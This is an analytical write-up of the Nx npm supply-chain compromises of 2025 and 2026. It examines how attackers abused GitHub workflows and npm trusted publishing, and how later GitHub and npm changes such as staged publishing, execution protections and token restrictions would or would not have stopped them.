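Nx's new method is called trusted publishing. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) appeared on 31 July, less than four weeks before the malicious releases. The owner of a package tells npm which repository and which workflow file may publish it. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement that describes the run and soon expires, and npm compares the statement with the owner's settings. (Developers call the statement an OIDC token, after the OpenID Connect standard.)

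With trusted publishing in place, the attacker's altered script would have found no long-lived npm token in publish.yml, and the attacker would have had no token to publish with from their own computer two days later. But trusted publishing alone would not have kept them from publishing. They had run publish.yml in Nx's own repository, from a new branch, with a script they had written. According to npm's documentation, a package owner can specify the GitHub account, the repository, the workflow's filename and, optionally, a GitHub environment, but not the branch. Unless Nx had also restricted the environment, the script could have published malicious packages during the run, and npm would have given them valid provenance.

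The manual approval that Nx added to its releases closes much of this gap. In *Postmortem*, Nx's account of a later attack, Hsu explains that someone other than the person who started the workflow has to approve it. An attacker who started publish.yml with a stolen GITHUB_TOKEN would now need a team member's approval.

This approval probably did more to limit the risk from the leftover title checks than the two-factor rule that Security Lab cited. That rule applies to people who publish by hand, and according to npm's documentation, trusted publishers keep working as before when an owner bans tokens. Security Lab's "limited" also applies only to npm packages. A stolen GITHUB_TOKEN might still have let an outsider reach other secrets in the repository. Nx had replaced all of those secrets after the attack, but the new ones would have been just as exposed. Neither the advisory's list of repairs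 nor Strumpflohner's includes changing the repository's old read/write default to read-only.

At 3:28 PM on 27 August, Nx also began requiring approval before workflows ran on pull requests from any outside contributor, not just first-time ones, to keep unknown workflows from running unnoticed. This helps against a stranger who edits a workflow in a fork, but it probably would not have stopped the title check, which ran on pull_request_target. According to GitHub's documentation, such runs have been exempt from this kind of approval because their instructions come from the main repository.

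Nx's last repair added provenance checks to its own tools. *21.5.2* (2025), the release notes of 11 September, lists a check of Nx packages before "nx migrate", the command that updates a project to a newer version of Nx. Strumpflohner describes similar checks in Nx Console. These checks would have caught the August releases, which had no provenance. However, they do not protect anyone who installs nx directly with npm, and they cannot catch a malicious release made through the real workflow.

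### Would GitHub's later changes have stopped the attack?

GitHub's change of 8 December 2025 would have prevented the attack. Under the new rule, pull_request_target workflows are taken only from the default branch, so Nx's revert of 22 August would have worked. The rule also made the copies of the flawed workflow on the 21.4.x and website-21 branches harmless to the main repository without anyone having to delete them. It would not have helped during the 23 hours when the flawed workflow was on master, the default branch.

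GitHub's best-known change of June 2026 would not have prevented the Nx attack. It changed actions/checkout, the standard component that workflows use to download code. GitHub said that, from version 7, the component would not fetch a fork's pull request code in a pull_request_target run unless the maintainer set an option named "allow-unsafe-pr-checkout". GitHub scheduled the same protection for older supported versions on 16 July. *GitHub Actions Checkout Now Blocks Risky pull_request_target Checkouts* (Gooding, 2026) presents the Nx attack as part of the background to this change. But the attacker put the injected command in the pull request title, so the workflow that checked the title did not need to download any of their code. The attacker did need publish.yml to use their code, but they started that workflow with workflow_dispatch, which the new protection does not cover.

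In the same month, GitHub (2026) introduced a less prominent feature that fits the Nx case much better, called "workflow execution protections". Administrators set these rules outside the workflow files, and GitHub checks them before each run. A project can use them to prohibit pull_request_target, which would have kept the title check from running. It can also allow only maintainers to use workflow_dispatch. The attacker started publish.yml as github-actions[bot], so this second rule should have stopped them even after they had stolen the GITHUB_TOKEN. Changing a script on a new branch would not have got around it.

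The rules work only if someone sets them. GitHub released them as a public preview, and a team that does not realize its workflows are dangerous has little reason to look for them. Nx would have had to restrict its manual trigger when it already considered publish.yml carefully guarded.

### The malicious Nx Console of May 2026

On 18 May 2026 an attacker published version 18.95.0 of the Nx Console extension, which itself contained malware. In August 2025 the extension had been genuine and did harm only because it installed a malicious version of nx. The May 2026 attack did not affect the nx package or its official plugins.

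The attack began a week earlier at another project, TanStack, which makes JavaScript libraries. On 11 May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. All 84 carried valid provenance because the attacker had published them through TanStack's own trusted publishing setup.

Seventy-seven minutes later, a contributor to Nx installed one of them while working on a project outside the Nx organization. That project used pnpm, an alternative to npm, with a setting called minimum-release-age that should have rejected any version less than seven days old. But the setting only works from pnpm 10.16, and the project specified pnpm 10.14, which ignored it without a warning. Hsu considers this the gap that mattered most for the theft of credentials. That seems right, since a delay of even two hours would have blocked the installation.

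The malware took the token that GitHub's command-line tool had stored for the contributor. Fifty seconds after the installation began, the attacker used the token to push a commit with a workflow designed to steal secrets from the Nx organization, then deleted workflow runs in several repositories. TanStack's compromise became public that night, but the Nx team found its own repositories clean and did not realize that a contributor's computer had been infected.

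The August 2025 attacker had also deleted workflow runs, and the Nx team had found the traces in the audit log only three days later. In the second attack, the traces went unnoticed for a week. Nx started monitoring the log for such deletions only after that attack. Strumpflohner had written in September 2025 that Nx was securing its engineers' use of GitHub's command-line tool. By May 2026, contributors were supposed to keep the tool's token in a password manager, but nobody checked whether they did, and this contributor's computer was not set up that way.

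The attacker then needed a way to publish. A second person had to approve each release of the nx package, but any core contributor could release a version of Nx Console alone. Hsu calls this difference an oversight. The approval rule may have protected the nx package, but Hsu does not report that the attacker tried to publish to npm.

Microsoft's marketplace for VS Code extensions registered the upload of the malicious Nx Console version at 12:30 UTC, and its routine notification email reached a maintainer at 12:36. The maintainer was not expecting a release and withdrew the version at 12:47, 17 minutes after the upload. Nx's summary gives 11 minutes because it counts from the email. On Open VSX, a separate marketplace that editors related to VS Code can use, the malicious version went live at 12:33 and stayed up for 36 minutes. Open VSX sends no such emails, and the maintainer thought of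 checking it only after dealing with Microsoft's marketplace. *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026), an early analysis by the security company StepSecurity, stated that Open VSX was not affected, but Nx's later account contradicts this.

Nobody has a reliable count of the victims:

| Source of the count | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's marketplace | 28 | Installs |
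| Open VSX | 41, from 21 internet addresses | Downloads |
| Nx's own analytics | about 6,000 | Times the extension started |

The Nx figure should be higher than the number of people affected if some of them opened their editor more than once. Microsoft's figure looks far too low for an extension with about 2.2 million installs, many of which update automatically. Hsu suggests that Microsoft may have counted new installs but not updates, which would explain much of the gap. Nx and Microsoft had not resolved the discrepancy when the postmortem appeared.

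Even a few victims were enough for a serious breach, because one of them worked at GitHub. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that the extension updated itself on the employee's computer and that the intruders then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub's head of security and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) both identified Nx Console as the source.

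Nx now requires a second person's approval for Nx Console as well. It has moved its remaining npm publishing repositories to trusted publishing and banned direct use of GitHub's command-line tool on developers' machines.

### Trusted publishing when the attacker controls the workflow

The TanStack attacker extracted a short-lived trusted publishing credential from a runner's memory and published with it, although npm had written in its September 2025 documentation that these credentials "cannot be extracted or reused". The attacker again got in through pull_request_target, this time using a workflow that ran code from a fork. That code put malicious files into the cache, where GitHub keeps files to speed up later runs. TanStack's genuine release workflow then loaded those files, so the attacker's code executed inside a run that npm trusted. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, the attacker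 never changed the publishing workflow itself.

GitHub closed the caching route in June 2026 by stopping workflows that outsiders can trigger from writing to the default branch's cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This would not have affected the Nx attacker, who did not need the cache because they could start publish.yml directly.

A self-spreading attack that same month came closer to the Nx method. With stolen GitHub credentials, the malware created a new branch in each victim's repository and added a workflow file with the same name as the project's real release workflow. npm accepted the packages because the repository and filename were correct. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* (2026) recommends filling in the optional environment field at npm and restricting that environment on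 GitHub to the main branch. Both settings are necessary, because without the branch restriction an attacker can name the environment in their own workflow file.

Neither Strumpflohner nor Hsu mentions whether Nx filled in that field. It might not matter against an attacker with only a GITHUB_TOKEN, since that token cannot change workflow files and so cannot remove the approval step from publish.yml. The May 2026 intruder had a more powerful credential and added a workflow file. An approval step in publish.yml protects against such an attacker only if npm requires it.

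Valid provenance on malicious packages has since become almost ordinary. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten such versions in August, and Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described another compromised package in September. Provenance is still worth having, but it only identifies the workflow that built a package, so users can't tell from it whether the maintainers wanted that release.

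Bloom Security found a different weakness, which did not require control of anyone's workflow. Until a package's first release through trusted publishing, npm identified the trusted repository by its name rather than by GitHub's permanent ID. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that GitHub responded in October by canceling new configurations that are not successfully used within 48 hours. npm also began refusing trusted publishing from workflows triggered by issue comments, as it already did for those triggered by pull_request_target. Neither restriction would have applied to Nx's publish.yml, which the attacker triggered through workflow_dispatch.

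### Human approval at npm, and the tokens that remain

npm now offers a check that does not depend on the workflow at all. In May 2026 it introduced staged publishing, in which a release waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining it with trusted publishing, so that the workflow can upload a package but cannot release it. This has an advantage over the approval of a workflow run. In a case like TanStack's, the person approving the run might see nothing but a normal release, whereas somebody looking at the queue would find package versions that the team had never planned.

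In September npm made staging the default for trusted publishing configurations. Projects can still choose direct publishing, but GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) advises against it. Maintainers cannot approve a staged package until npm has scanned it for malware.

Another change would have made the August 2025 malware less effective on victims' machines. Since version 12, released in July 2026, the npm program runs postinstall scripts only if the user has allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Under that rule, installing a malicious nx would not have started telemetry.js by default. People on older versions don't have this protection, and an attacker can also put the malicious code in the package's main program and wait for someone to run it.

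npm has been slower to get rid of the kind of token that the attacker stole from Nx. It revoked its oldest type, classic tokens, in late 2025. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) also announced that new packages would require two-factor authentication by default, but existing packages, which would have included nx, kept their settings. Newer tokens could still skip the second factor if their owner had set them up that way. During the attacks of May 2026, Hartman notes, GitHub canceled about 61,000 of these that had permission to publish.

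Since the end of July 2026, npm tokens that bypass two-factor authentication can no longer be used to add maintainers, create more tokens or change a package's publishing settings, but they can still be used to publish. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) sets a target of January 2027 for ending direct publishing with these tokens, after which a maintainer will have to approve any release made with one. Until then, if a project keeps one in its repository's secrets, as Nx did, an attacker can steal it in the same way and publish with it directly, unless the project has set npm to reject tokens.
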